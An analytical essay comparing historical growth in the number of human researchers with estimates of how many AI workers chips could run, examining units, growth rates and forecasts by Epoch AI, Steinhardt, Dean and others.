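# How Much Research Labour Advanced AI Could Supply, Compared with Past Growth in Research Effort

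## What is being compared, and in what units

Technological progress depends in part on how much labour goes into research, and until recently people supplied nearly all of it. The number of researchers grows slowly because it takes more than two decades to raise and train one. Artificial intelligence (AI) that can do some of the same thinking does not have this limit, because anyone with enough chips can run another copy. Many forecasts about science, the economy and AI itself therefore depend on estimates of how much research labour AI could supply, and how soon.

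In the best-known version of the claim, MacAskill and Moorhouse (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025) say that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times faster. They expect this to remain true until AI surpasses human thinking ability, and afterwards. Once the AI total starts to rival the human total, the growth of the two combined must rise enormously, and they conclude that technology would then advance much faster.

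The reasoning behind the claim goes back at least to Good (1965), who in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, trace the idea to a 1951 text by Alan Turing. In this early form, the argument needs no numbers and only one machine, whose advantage lies entirely in how well it thinks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), recast the question in terms of growth rates, asking how large a return a mind gets from putting its cognitive work back into improving itself. He left this as an open problem.

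The recent estimates count workers instead. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that one company's hardware could run about seven million AI workers. Chan and Winter's group, which includes researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, estimated 2 to 200 million for one developer, assuming that AI reaches the level of human experts and costs no more to run than it does today. It is not at all obvious that the same units can measure both the quality of one mind and the size of a workforce.

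### The terms

Cognitive labour is the thinking part of work, such as reasoning, designing, coding, analysing and writing. A chemist does cognitive labour when planning a synthesis and physical labour when handling the glassware. Research effort is the total labour going into research at a given time, adjusted for the productivity of those doing it. It depends on the number of researchers and their average productivity for humans, and on how many systems are running and how capable each one is for AI.

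MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort in researcher-equivalents, the number of additional human researchers needed to make the same contribution. They specify that these researchers work remotely, which keeps physical labour out of the comparison. AI reaches parity when it contributes as much to research as all human researchers do, which has the same effect as doubling their number.

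Their paper also uses "parity" more loosely, for AI systems that can collectively do almost all the cognitive work in research that people can do. AI could reach parity in one sense without reaching it in the other. Suppose that AI could do everything a good researcher does at a desk, but that the available chips could run only 100,000 such systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse picture this as the starting point, against roughly ten million human researchers. AI would then match human researchers in range of ability but contribute only about 1% as much as they do. Conversely, a collection of narrow systems might contribute as much as ten million people while being unable to do half of what researchers do. An argument about the growth of total effort needs AI's contribution to be large, so only parity of contribution fits it.

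### How many could run, and how much they contribute

An AI worker is the amount of running AI needed to do what one person does in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. With this unit, we can estimate how many AI workers existing chips could run, how many are running, how many of those work on research, and how much they contribute. Writers on the subject easily confuse these quantities, which may differ greatly. In an invented example, a company's chips could run seven million AI workers. A third of them are busy at a given moment, one in fifty busy workers is doing research, and each of these adds a tenth of what a human researcher would. The company then has about 4,700 researcher-equivalents, so quoting seven million as its research workforce overstates it by a factor of 1,500.

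Chips and software determine how many AI agents could run, but the number actually running depends on whether anybody has work for them. That work is not guaranteed, and in October 2026 Jason Li and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI asked whether there would be any for the hundreds of millions of agents that new data centres could support. Even careful estimates can mix capacity with actual use. Epoch AI based its figure of seven million partly on the computing power available for running models and partly on the number of messages that users send to ChatGPT.

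The number of AIs working on research depends on how computing power is allocated. Much of the AI running today serves the general public. The web edition of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* does not assume that most AI resources will go to research, only that a significant fraction will. Its growth estimate does assume that this fraction stays roughly constant. AI research effort would grow faster than the AI population if companies shifted computing power towards their own laboratories, and more slowly if paying customers bid it away.

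Contribution is the hardest to determine. Epoch AI says its count applies only to tasks that AI can already do, so seven million AI workers could not take over the jobs of seven million people. Current systems cannot do some of what people do, however much computing power they are given. Kelly Hong and Greg Burnham tested frontier models on realistic, open-ended tasks from their own institute's work. In their October 2026 report, on Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* page, they found that the models handle well-defined tasks reliably but fail in the more open-ended parts, which prevents full automation. Future models may overcome these failures, but a difficulty would remain even if they were as good as any expert. Phil Trammell, in a July 2026 report on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* page, argues that progress from millions of virtual researchers may run into a cap, because somebody has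 to divide the work among them, coordinate it and combine the results.

A count of workers can also undervalue better thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat "the world", a team in which four world-class players suggested moves and tens of thousands of people analysed and voted. Adding more voters would probably not have helped, in which case no finite number of them equals one Kasparov. Chan and colleagues make the same point about research, where a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. Their model of how AI research feeds back into better AI nevertheless assumes that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to gains in capability, an assumption they call potentially questionable. They need some such assumption because nobody has yet worked out how to convert an improvement in capability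 into a number of people.

The 25-fold yearly growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse derive is growth in how many AI systems of a given ability could run. It equals growth in research effort only if the share of systems in use, the share doing research and the contribution of each system all stay constant. They think it is reasonable to assume that effort grows in line with the population, though they acknowledge room for disagreement. They also expect this assumption to underestimate growth in effort, because developers can spend the same resources on smarter systems instead of more systems.

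### Levels and growth rates

Nobody can tell from a growth rate alone when AI labour will begin to matter. One also needs the level, that is, the amount of AI labour at some date. Suppose that AI research effort now stands at 1% of human research effort. To reach parity it must grow a hundredfold. At 25-fold a year this takes log 100 ÷ log 25, or about 1.4 years. At twofold a year it takes log 100 ÷ log 2, or about 6.6 years. (Human effort grows in the meantime. At 4% a year that hardly changes the fast case and stretches the slow one to about seven years.)

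Suppose the true level is a hundredth of the assumed 1%. With 25-fold annual growth, parity comes 1.4 years later. With twofold growth it comes 6.6 years later, which moves a forecast from the early 2030s to about 2040. The level therefore matters little to an argument that relies on very fast growth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse are fairly vague about it. But such an argument depends almost entirely on whether the growth rate is right and lasts until parity.

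The example also shows how AI research effort can grow quickly while barely affecting the total. If AI effort starts at 1% of human effort and doubles in a year, the combined effort of people and AI grows by about 5% that year, compared with 4% for people alone. If AI effort instead grows 25-fold a year from the same start, combined effort grows by about 28% in the first year. In the year after AI effort equals human effort, combined effort grows thirteenfold.

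The multiple in the original claim, "hundreds of times faster", also depends partly on using a year as the period. MacAskill and Moorhouse divide one annual percentage by another: 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400%, and 2,400 divided by 4 is 600. In monthly percentages, the same growth is about 31% against 0.33%, a multiple of 94. AI labour doubles about every eleven weeks and human research effort about every eighteen years, so the ratio of doubling times is 82. The gap is huge on all three measures.

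### AlphaFold as a test of the unit

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, has predicted the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200 million proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion research-hours to match one year of its output. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 150 million researcher-years, or fifteen times the yearly labour of all the world's researchers. The human labour needed to replace an output is a poor measure of research effort. By that measure, one specialised program would have put AI far past parity with human researchers several years ago, but science as a whole plainly did not speed up sixteenfold.

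The estimate itself is open to doubt, because spending 300 billion hours in 80 years would take nearly two million people working full time on protein structures. That is close to a fifth of all researchers, which is hard to believe for one branch of biology. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't show how they reached either figure. Predicted structures are also not quite the same product as measured ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that AlphaFold mostly gives the final shape without explaining why a protein folds as it does, and that experiments allow a finer analysis of properties that matter for drugs.

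But even if the estimate were exact, we could not infer from it how much research effort AlphaFold supplied. It amounts to some 1,500 hours per structure, or about nine months of one person's work, and no laboratory would have spent that long on each of 200 million proteins, many of which nobody was studying. AlphaFold could predict so many structures because each prediction takes little effort. By the definition of a researcher-equivalent, AlphaFold's contribution is the number of extra researchers biology would have needed to be as far along as it is now without AlphaFold. Those researchers would have been free to work on whatever they judged most useful. They would have determined the structures they needed and spent the rest of their time on something else, so the number is surely far below 150 million, though nobody seems to have worked it out.

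The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful commercial plain-paper copier, illustrates the difference. It spared researchers trips to the library, and MacAskill and Moorhouse mention it, while making a different point, as an invention that sped up research lastingly but insignificantly. Copying the same pages by hand would have taken a great many clerks, but the copier did not advance science as much as that many additional scientists would have. Once copying was easy, progress depended on the work that remained. AlphaFold did much more for biology than the copier did, but its output is also only one ingredient among several. Biologists must still find out what a protein does in a cell and whether a drug that binds to it helps a patient.

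Growth economics also requires a measure of contribution. Economists use an idea production function, a formula that gives the rate of technological progress from research effort and the level of technology already reached. More effort brings faster progress, but usually less than proportionally, because researchers working at the same time repeat or obstruct each other's work. Economists call this duplication penalty "stepping on toes". As technology advances, the next improvement also tends to need more effort, an effect known as the rising difficulty of ideas, or "fishing out". MacAskill and Moorhouse put AI research effort into such a function as if that many human researchers had joined the world's laboratories. Using the number of AI workers that the chips could run therefore assumes that every one of them is running, does research, and contributes as much to it as a person would.

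## How many people do research, and how fast their number has grown

The world had about 12 million researchers in 2023. This estimate multiplies a world population of about 8.1 billion by 1,486 researchers per million people, up from 1,141 per million in 2015. Both rates are from UNESCO, the usual source, which compiles national surveys of employers. Its latest figures appear in the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026).

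Earlier UNESCO counts were lower, at 7.8 million researchers in 2013 and, as Science|Business reported, 8.8 million in 2018. The newer series implies more than 9.5 million for 2018, so UNESCO has probably revised its estimates upwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure of "roughly ten million" was about right for 2020 but is somewhat low today. If growth has continued at its recent rate, there are 13 to 14 million researchers in 2026.

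### Heads and full-time equivalents

These totals are in full-time equivalents. Our World in Data, which republishes the series, defines these as the hours actually spent on research and development (R&D) divided by the hours people conventionally work. A lecturer who spends two days a week on research and three on teaching therefore counts as 0.4 of a researcher. The totals include master's and doctoral students who do research. Full-time equivalents are better than headcount for a comparison with AI, because an AI worker is also a measure of working time.

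A headcount is always larger, by an amount that depends on who is counted. In *How many researchers are there in the world?*, Ayan, Haak and Ginther (2021) started from UNESCO data for 105 countries and found 14.3 million full-time equivalents in R&D for 2014 to 2018. Their total is well above UNESCO's number of researchers for the same years because it includes the technicians, managers and clerks who directly support the work.

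Ayan and colleagues then used a US survey that asks graduates what they do at work. About 3.4 million people named R&D as their main activity, 6.1 million named it as their secondary one, and another 11.3 million spent at least a tenth of their time on it. The researchers gave each group a weight, from 1 for full-time workers whose main activity is R&D down to 0.05 for part-time workers who do a little of it. This gave 5.65 million full-time equivalents, 2.6 times UNESCO's figure for the United States. They chose the weights themselves, but counting only people whose main activity is R&D still gives 3.2 million full-time equivalents, about 1.5 times UNESCO's 2.2 million. UNESCO extrapolated its US figure from a baseline about twenty years old, which may explain part of the difference.

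In what they call a thought experiment, Ayan and colleagues applied the American ratio to other countries, adjusting for the share of people with a degree.

| Who counts | Unit | World total |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, 2023 (from UNESCO's density) | Full-time equivalents | about 12 million |
| All R&D personnel, 2014–2018 (UNESCO data) | Full-time equivalents | 14.3 million |
| R&D personnel, extrapolated from the US survey | Full-time equivalents | 23.2 million |
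| People whose main activity is R&D, extrapolated | Heads | 35 million |
| People whose main or secondary activity is R&D, extrapolated | Heads | 97 million |

Ayan and colleagues treat the 97 million and UNESCO's 14 million as estimates of the same quantity. But much of the sevenfold gap arises because the first figure counts heads and the second counts full-time equivalents, and nearly two thirds of the 97 million do research only as a secondary activity. In the published version of their study, *How many people in the world do research and development?* (2023), they also argue that UNESCO's count for 2013 must be too low because it covered only the G20 countries, about a tenth of all countries. This omission matters less than it may seem because Europe, Northern America, and Eastern and South-Eastern Asia have 82% of the world's researchers, while sub-Saharan Africa has 88 per million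 people, or little more than 100,000 in all. Undercounting within the large research countries is a more serious problem.

How much this uncertainty affects a forecast depends on how fast AI research effort grows. If the human baseline were 97 million instead of ten million, parity would come eight or nine months later if AI effort grew 25-fold each year, and more than three years later if it only doubled each year.

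### The people who work on AI

Far fewer people develop the most advanced AI. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, employed on the order of 10,000 people in total, not all of them researchers. The estimate leaves out universities and the many firms that do AI research without training frontier models.

Even so, the 10,000 people at the frontier laboratories are fewer than one in a thousand of the world's researchers. The 100,000 AI systems that MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine at the start would add about 1% to research worldwide, but they would outnumber the laboratories' staff ten to one. AI labour could therefore become large relative to human labour in AI research several years before it does in science as a whole. Epoch AI raises this possibility, noting that seven million digital workers would be a small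 number compared with the world's working population but a large one compared with its AI researchers.

### Recent growth

According to the UN Statistics Division, the number of researchers grew by 4.4% a year from 2015 to 2023. The number of researchers per million people grew by about 3.4% a year and the population by about 1%, so about a quarter of the increase came from population growth and the rest from a rising share of people doing research. MacAskill and Moorhouse put annual growth at "less than 5%" and link to a chart of researchers per million people, but their claim also holds for the total number.

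The number of researchers grew by 5.7% a year in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia and by 2.9% in Europe and Northern America, and by 2023 each region had about 41% of the world total. Global spending on R&D grew slightly faster than the global number of researchers, at 4.9% a year after inflation. Spending growth has slowed more recently, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) estimates that spending rose by close to 3% in 2024.

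### Effective researchers

Research effort also depends on researchers' skill and equipment, which a count of full-time equivalents leaves out. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses the "effective number of researchers", calculated by dividing all R&D spending in a country or an industry by the wage of people qualified to do the research. This gives the number of scientists the money could employ if all of it went on salaries.

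Clancy gives an example in *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, an essay for the OECD that shares its title with the paper. Suppose an industry spends $20 million on research in 1950, when a scientist earns $20,000 a year, and $80 million in 2000, when a scientist earns $80,000. Dividing spending by salary gives 1,000 effective researchers in both years. Spending has quadrupled only because salaries have, so research effort has not changed. If half the money goes on equipment and materials, the industry employs 500 scientists in each year.

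Dividing research spending by the wage removes the growth that comes only from rising wages across the economy. It also gives more weight to people who earn more, so a scientist on twice the standard salary counts as two. But the measure can rise without anyone being hired. In Clancy's example, a laboratory that bought an $8 million instrument in 2000 would gain 100 effective researchers. The measure would also count AI labour by its cost, regardless of what it contributed. If an AI worker cost a tenth of the standard salary, ten of them would count as one researcher, even if each did as much as a person.

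For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues find that the effective number of researchers has risen roughly 20-fold since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year. They evidently compare averages for whole decades, because a 20-fold rise at that rate takes about 71 years, roughly the time from the middle of the 1930s to the middle of the 2000s. The same rate over the 85 years from 1930 to 2015 would give a 36-fold rise.

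The Bloom series covers only the United States. Its growth rate of 4.3% a year is close to the 4.4% for UNESCO's worldwide count only by coincidence, since the first rate is for American spending divided by American wages over seven decades and the second is for people's working time worldwide over eight years. We can make a rough worldwide version of the Bloom measure for recent years. If researchers' wages rose by 1% a year after inflation, spending growth of 4.9% means that the effective number of researchers grew by just under 4% a year. These rates are so close that the choice among them hardly affects the contrast with AI.

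### What the added researchers produced

Bloom and colleagues built their measure to find out whether research has become less productive. In many models of economic growth, the growth rate equals the effective number of researchers times their productivity, so research productivity is a technology's growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers working on it. If the effective number of researchers rises 20-fold and the technology keeps improving at the same percentage rate, research productivity has fallen to a twentieth of its earlier level.

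Total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from given quantities of labour and capital, is a measure of technology for the economy as a whole. Its growth has not sped up to match the added research effort, so research productivity has fallen sharply.

Computer chips are their best-known case. The number of transistors that fit on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century, a regularity known as Moore's law. Each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, which means that effort has grown by between 6 and 7% a year. In farming, as Chicago Booth summarises the results, average yields of the main American crops have doubled since 1969. The effective number of researchers rose almost 24-fold for corn and soybeans over that time, and six- to tenfold for cotton and wheat. In health, research effort rose almost 16-fold while life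 expectancy climbed by about two years per decade. (Here the researchers measured effort by clinical trials and scientific articles, not by spending.)

Each of these measures has its critics. Henry Kressel, whose essay appears in the same OECD volume as Clancy's, accepts that doubling the number of transistors has become harder but points out that chips have also improved in other ways, such as energy efficiency. Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel argue that most progress comes from new kinds of technology. Faster horses may become ever harder to breed, for example, but that stops mattering once somebody builds a car. This is a serious objection to any study of a single technology. The health results partly answer it, because the effort needed to save a year of life rose even as doctors adopted new kinds of treatment, such as antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy.

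Bloom and colleagues also looked at firms, which can switch to any profitable technology, and found that a given percentage rise in sales, employment or market value takes more and more research. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found the same in China and Germany. However, these broader measures can change for reasons unrelated to technology. A firm can grow because its market grows, and total factor productivity growth can slow because, for example, consumers spend more of their income on services.

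### Percentages or absolute gains

The main dispute is whether to measure gains from research as percentages or as absolute amounts. Clancy illustrates it with American corn. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research in the United States stayed roughly constant, and corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from about 100 bushels to about 150. As yields grew, the same annual gain shrank from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research productivity therefore fell by a third under the definition that Bloom and colleagues use, which is based on percentage growth, but it did not fall when measured in bushels.

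If each researcher adds a fixed amount to a technology, research productivity, measured as percentage growth per researcher, must fall in inverse proportion to the technology's level. The decline would then result from the choice of unit. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on the paper, asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark, and why anyone should be surprised that innovations add less to the well-being of people who are already much richer.

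There are good reasons to use percentages. Living standards have grown at a fairly steady percentage rate, and in the models that explain this, technology must also grow at a steady percentage rate. Many discoveries also bring proportional gains. For example, a new material might let engineers fit 5% more transistors on a chip, whether the chip had a thousand or a billion. We can check how much the choice of unit matters in each case, so we don't have to settle which is right.

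For the economy as a whole, research became less productive whether its output is measured as percentage growth or as absolute gains in productivity. If total factor productivity grew by 1.5% a year for 70 years, both its level and its absolute annual gain would be 2.8 times as large at the end. The effective number of researchers rose 20-fold over the same period, so the absolute gain per researcher would have fallen about sevenfold.

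In chip research, by contrast, absolute gains have grown far faster than effort. Doubling every two years raises transistor density about four-million-fold in 44 years, while research effort rose 18-fold over the same period. Each researcher now adds more than 200,000 times as many transistors per chip as in the early 1970s, but only an eighteenth as much in percentage terms. Absolute gain is a poor measure of chip research because it would make today's engineers look hundreds of thousands of times better than their predecessors. Moore's law also doesn't fit the idea that a fixed effort brings a fixed absolute gain.

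For corn, whether the bushels gained per researcher fell depends on which research one counts. If effort on corn and soybeans rose almost 24-fold while yields only doubled, then bushels gained per researcher fell sharply, as did the percentage gain per researcher. If one counts all agricultural research, which was flat from 1980 to 2008, bushels gained per researcher did not fall. Both effort figures can be true, because research on two crops can grow rapidly while the total stays constant. The choice of which research to count matters here at least as much as the choice between measuring gains in percentages and in bushels.

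Some of the evidence Clancy reviews avoids the problem because it doesn't involve growth rates. The number of new drugs discovered per dollar of research has fallen dramatically. Before the 1970s, nearly 90% of Nobel Prizes in the sciences went to work published in the preceding 20 years, and now the share is closer to 50%. Staša Milojević counted distinct phrases in equal-sized samples of paper titles to gauge how many ideas scientists were exploring. The number had grown since 1900 but began to decline after 2005. None of these is a direct count of ideas, but most point to diminishing returns.

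Clancy concludes that the two sides largely agree about the data, which show that steady percentage progress has almost always taken a growing research effort. They disagree about what to call this pattern and why it happens. One possible cause is that easier discoveries get made first. The cause could also lie in how people organise research, for instance in companies doing less basic science, the ageing of the scientific workforce or the pressure on scientists to collect citations. The cause matters for AI because AI labour would face the first problem just as people do but might avoid some of the second. Forecasters who take their parameters from the work of Bloom and colleagues usually have to treat the two causes as one.

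### Three centuries of growth

UNESCO's series of researchers per million people begins in 1996, so estimates for earlier periods rely on publications and other indirect evidence. The best-known is by the historian Derek de Solla Price, who estimated in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that science had doubled in size every 10 to 15 years since the seventeenth century, or grown by about 5 to 7% a year. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years, seven-eighths of everyone who has ever become a scientist did so in the last 45 years. This is why Price could say that most of the scientists who had ever lived were alive in his day.

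Clancy reports that papers per author stayed very stable through the twentieth century and have risen only slightly since, so growth in papers overstates growth in the number of authors by little. Authorship is a fair sign of who does research, at least among the highly trained. Ayan and colleagues found that more than 80% of American doctorate-holders in R&D jobs had at least one publication.

At today's growth rate of 4.4% a year, the number of researchers doubles every 16 years, slightly slower than the slow end of Price's range. The number has thus grown exponentially for about three hundred years, but always at a slow rate compared with the growth of computing. It has grown faster for a time in individual countries and fields, especially in wartime, when governments moved people into research from other work.

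### What limits the number of researchers

Price did not expect the growth to last, because science was growing faster than the population and would eventually run out of people. That limit is still far off, since researchers make up only 0.15% of the world's population. If that share kept growing at its recent rate, everyone on Earth would be a researcher in almost two centuries, so the growth must slow before then. In the very long run, the number of researchers can grow no faster than the population, which now grows by about 1% a year.

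A more realistic ceiling is the density of researchers in the countries that already do the most research. Europe and Northern America have 4,358 researchers per million people. If the whole world reached that density, today's population would include about 35 million researchers, nearly three times the present number. At the recent pace, this would take a little over 30 years. Density can rise beyond that level, but it does not always keep rising. In Australia and New Zealand, the region with the highest density, it fell from 4,952 to 4,864 per million between 2015 and 2023.

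Nobody knows what share of people could do research well. As the share who work in research rises, employers may have to recruit people less suited to it than their current researchers, in which case effort would grow more slowly than headcount. But many people who would be good at research never get the chance. Women are 31.4% of the world's researchers, and if as many women as men took part, the workforce would be 37% larger. The low density of researchers in Africa and Southern Asia is surely due more to a lack of money and schooling than to a lack of talent.

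The supply of educated people is not currently the tightest constraint on the number of researchers. The number of students in higher education has more than doubled in two decades, according to UNESCO figures in The PIE News' *Global HE enrolment reaches 269 million as student mobility triples* (2026). There are now more than 20 students for every researcher. But research posts also need funding, and R&D spending rose only from 1.71% of world output in 2015 to 1.92% in 2023. Research also competes with other employers for graduates. In OECD countries, R&D personnel have reached almost 1.6% of total employment, while information and communication technology professionals grew from 2.0% to 3.1% between 2017 and 2024, according to DevelopmentAid's *Research and innovation workforce keeps expanding across the OECD* (2026).

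Even with enough money, the research workforce can only expand slowly because researchers take years to train. If a research career lasts 35 years, a workforce of 12 million growing by 4.4% a year needs close to 700,000 newcomers annually, most of them for new posts and the rest to replace retirees. Doubling the workforce in a single year would require more than 12 million newcomers, about 18 times as many, and most of them would have had to begin their studies six to ten years before anyone decided to hire them.

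## How many AI workers a stock of chips could run

Every estimate of how many AI workers a stock of chips could run divides the available computing power by the amount one worker needs. The supply is fairly well known, because chips are expensive and several research institutes track who buys them. The amount one worker needs is much less certain, and forecasters have inferred it from the human brain, from the computing power used to train a model, and from the amount of text a model produces while doing a task. Estimates of how many workers one company could run in autumn 2025 range from about 100,000 to 80 million.

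### Dividing by the computing power of a brain

The simplest method supposes that an AI worker needs as much computing power as a human brain:

AI workers = operations the chips perform per day ÷ operations a brain performs per day

Epoch AI works this out for OpenAI as a comparison with its own estimate. It estimates that OpenAI had enough computing power to run models at about 10²⁵ operations a day. A common guess for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ a day. Dividing gives about 116,000 workers running 24 hours a day, which Epoch AI rounds to 100,000. A person works for about eight hours a day, so each of these does three working days in every calendar day, and the 116,000 count as about 350,000 by the definition of an AI worker.

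The Nvidia H100, a chip that forecasters use as a unit of computing power, also performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second (Dean, 2025, *Compute Forecast*), so by this method one chip equals one brain. Epoch AI estimates that the New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon and Anthropic use, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, so it would match 700,000 brains if the chips ran at full speed. They rarely run that fast. At the 5 to 30% of full speed that Epoch AI assumes for running models, the data centre would match between 35,000 and 210,000 brains.

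The method's main weakness is that an AI system need not use as many operations as a brain to do the same task. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, uses 100 to 600 billion operations to produce one token, a piece of text about three quarters of a word long. At human thinking speed, about eight tokens a second, that is 200 to 1,200 times less computing than the brain's supposed 10¹⁵ operations a second. The brain method therefore probably underestimates how many current systems a stock of chips could run on the tasks those systems can do. It may work better for future systems that can do everything a person can, if they turn out to need far more computing power.

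### What the training chips could run afterwards

Developers train a leading model on tens of thousands of chips, but running one copy takes only a few dozen, as Epoch AI points out. When training ends, the developer still has the chips and can use them to run copies:

years of AI work = operations spent on training ÷ operations needed to run one copy for a year

Holden Karnofsky used this method in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He assumed that a developer would train the first human-level AI around 2036 with 10³⁰ operations, and that each copy would need 10¹⁴ operations a second. The same amount of computation would run one copy for 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, so the developer could run several hundred million copies for a year each. Karnofsky based these numbers on a report by Ajeya Cotra, which uses the brain as one of its guides, but he assumed that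 each copy would need a tenth of the computation in the report's central estimate. With the central estimate, the developer could run about 30 million copies for a year.

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) starts from language models instead. Training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (a number the model adjusts as it learns) for each token of training text, and generating a token takes about two per parameter. With the computation used to train it, a model of any size can therefore generate about three times as many tokens as it was trained on. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) was trained on 300 billion tokens, so it could have generated about 900 billion with the same computation. At 500 tokens a minute, Steinhardt's figure for human thinking, that is 3,400 years of non-stop thought.

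For 2030, Steinhardt projected a training run of 10²⁸ operations, about 33,000 times as many as for GPT-3. The most efficient recipe increases model size and training text by the same factor, so each grows by the square root of 33,000, or about 180-fold. Only the extra text adds to the years of work, which rise to 620,000. GPT-3 was also four times larger than was efficient for the computation used to train it, and correcting for this gives 2.5 million years. Steinhardt lowered the figure to 1.8 million because developers may run short of text, and put the chance that the true number lies between 400,000 and 10 million at about 50%.

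Karnofsky's larger training budget explains only part of the gap between the two forecasts. If Steinhardt had also assumed 10³⁰ operations, his forecast would be about 18 million years of work.

Both forecasts give a total amount of work, and the number of workers depends on how fast the developer's chips can do it. If the training run lasted 1.2 years, as Steinhardt supposes, the chips used for it could run 1.5 million copies at once. A three-month run would have needed almost five times as many chips, which could run 7.2 million copies. Both counts are probably somewhat high, because chips do less useful work per second when running a model than when training one.

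### Copies and speed

How much research the copies could do depends on their speed as well as their number. *Compute Forecast*, Dean's supplement to *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will run 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027, each producing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 at 430 tokens a second by the end of the year. Its summary gives about a million copies for the end of the year, which does not match its table. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, expects that the chips used to train a powerful AI could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this fits the size of the clusters projected for about 2027.

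The table multiplies copies by speed, taking human thinking speed as 500 tokens a minute.

| Forecast | Copies at a time | Speed compared with a person | Equivalent number of people thinking non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, about 2036 | several hundred million | about the same | several hundred million |
| Steinhardt, 2030 | 1.5 million | about the same | 1.5 million |
| Dean, early 2027 | 300,000 | 28 times | 8 million |
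| Dean, end of 2027 | 600,000 | 52 times | 31 million |
| Amodei, about 2027 | millions | 10 to 100 times | tens to hundreds of millions |

Dean has the fewest copies but more total thinking than Steinhardt, and he gets it from only 6% of the company's computing power.

A developer can make each copy of a model faster by running fewer copies, but this lowers total output. For every token, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. If it serves hundreds of copies together, each reading of the parameters serves all of them, but it must also read what each copy has written so far, which slows every copy down. Dean gives an example with 1,000 specialised chips of the kind he expects in 2027, which could run either 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens a second. Each copy in the second arrangement is 30 times faster, but total output is 93% lower.

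Steinhardt proposes a gentler rule: making a model 25 times faster cuts its total output fivefold. He concludes that the 2030 system could do 360,000 years of work in three days at 125 times human speed, but under his rule this would take 2.4 months. If chips can run 1.8 million copies at five times human speed, they can run only 14,400 at 125 times human speed, and these would do 14,400 years of work in three days.

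Some loss of output may still be worth accepting to make each worker faster. Much research consists of long chains of steps, each depending on the last, and extra copies cannot finish such a chain sooner. A few fast workers are also less likely than many slow ones to duplicate each other's work. But speed helps little when a worker has to wait for a laboratory experiment or a slow program, a limit Amodei also mentions.

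### Counting tokens

Total output avoids the choice between copies and speed, and developers sometimes publish figures for it. The third method therefore divides the tokens that a company's models produce by the tokens needed for a day's work:

AI workers = tokens produced per day ÷ tokens needed for one working day

Epoch AI estimated the tokens in two ways. The first starts from OpenAI's chips, which were equivalent to about 1.1 million H100s. OpenAI used 44% of that capacity, or 480,000 H100s, to run models, and the rest for training and experiments. The 480,000 were enough for the 10²⁵ operations a day. At 100 to 600 billion operations per token, they could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

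The second method starts from usage. ChatGPT handled 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, almost six times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Epoch AI added a quarter for companies that use the models through their own software, which brought the total to 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

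To convert tokens into workers, Epoch AI first assumed that a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers.

The figure of 380 words a minute is shaky. Steinhardt, who used it earlier, traces it to a 1990 study by Rodney Korba, which found that people think in flashes of words rather than in sentences. The flashes come at 380 words a minute, but the same thoughts written out in full would come to about 4,200 words a minute. Steinhardt chose the lower number because it is close to how fast people read and listen. With the higher number, a working day takes 2.7 million tokens, and the chips could run 7 million workers instead of 80 million.

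Epoch AI also used results from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI agents. It then calculates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in about half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more of the shorter ones and fewer of the longer ones. The model might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, because the time horizon measures how difficult a task the model can do, based on how long people take, and not how long the model can keep running.

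To count workers, Epoch AI needed only the number of tokens GPT-5 spent on these tasks. A task that takes a person an hour typically took 100,000 to 1 million tokens, so eight hours' worth would take 0.8 to 8 million. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by these numbers gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. This calculation treats a working day as eight separate one-hour tasks. A single task that takes a person all day is harder, and the model might fail at it however many tokens it used.

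Epoch AI combined the two conversions because neither fits every kind of work. In translation, for example, GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens than a person's thinking would amount to. The combined median is 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median is close to the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the estimate of 80 million seems to have widened the interval more than it raised the median.

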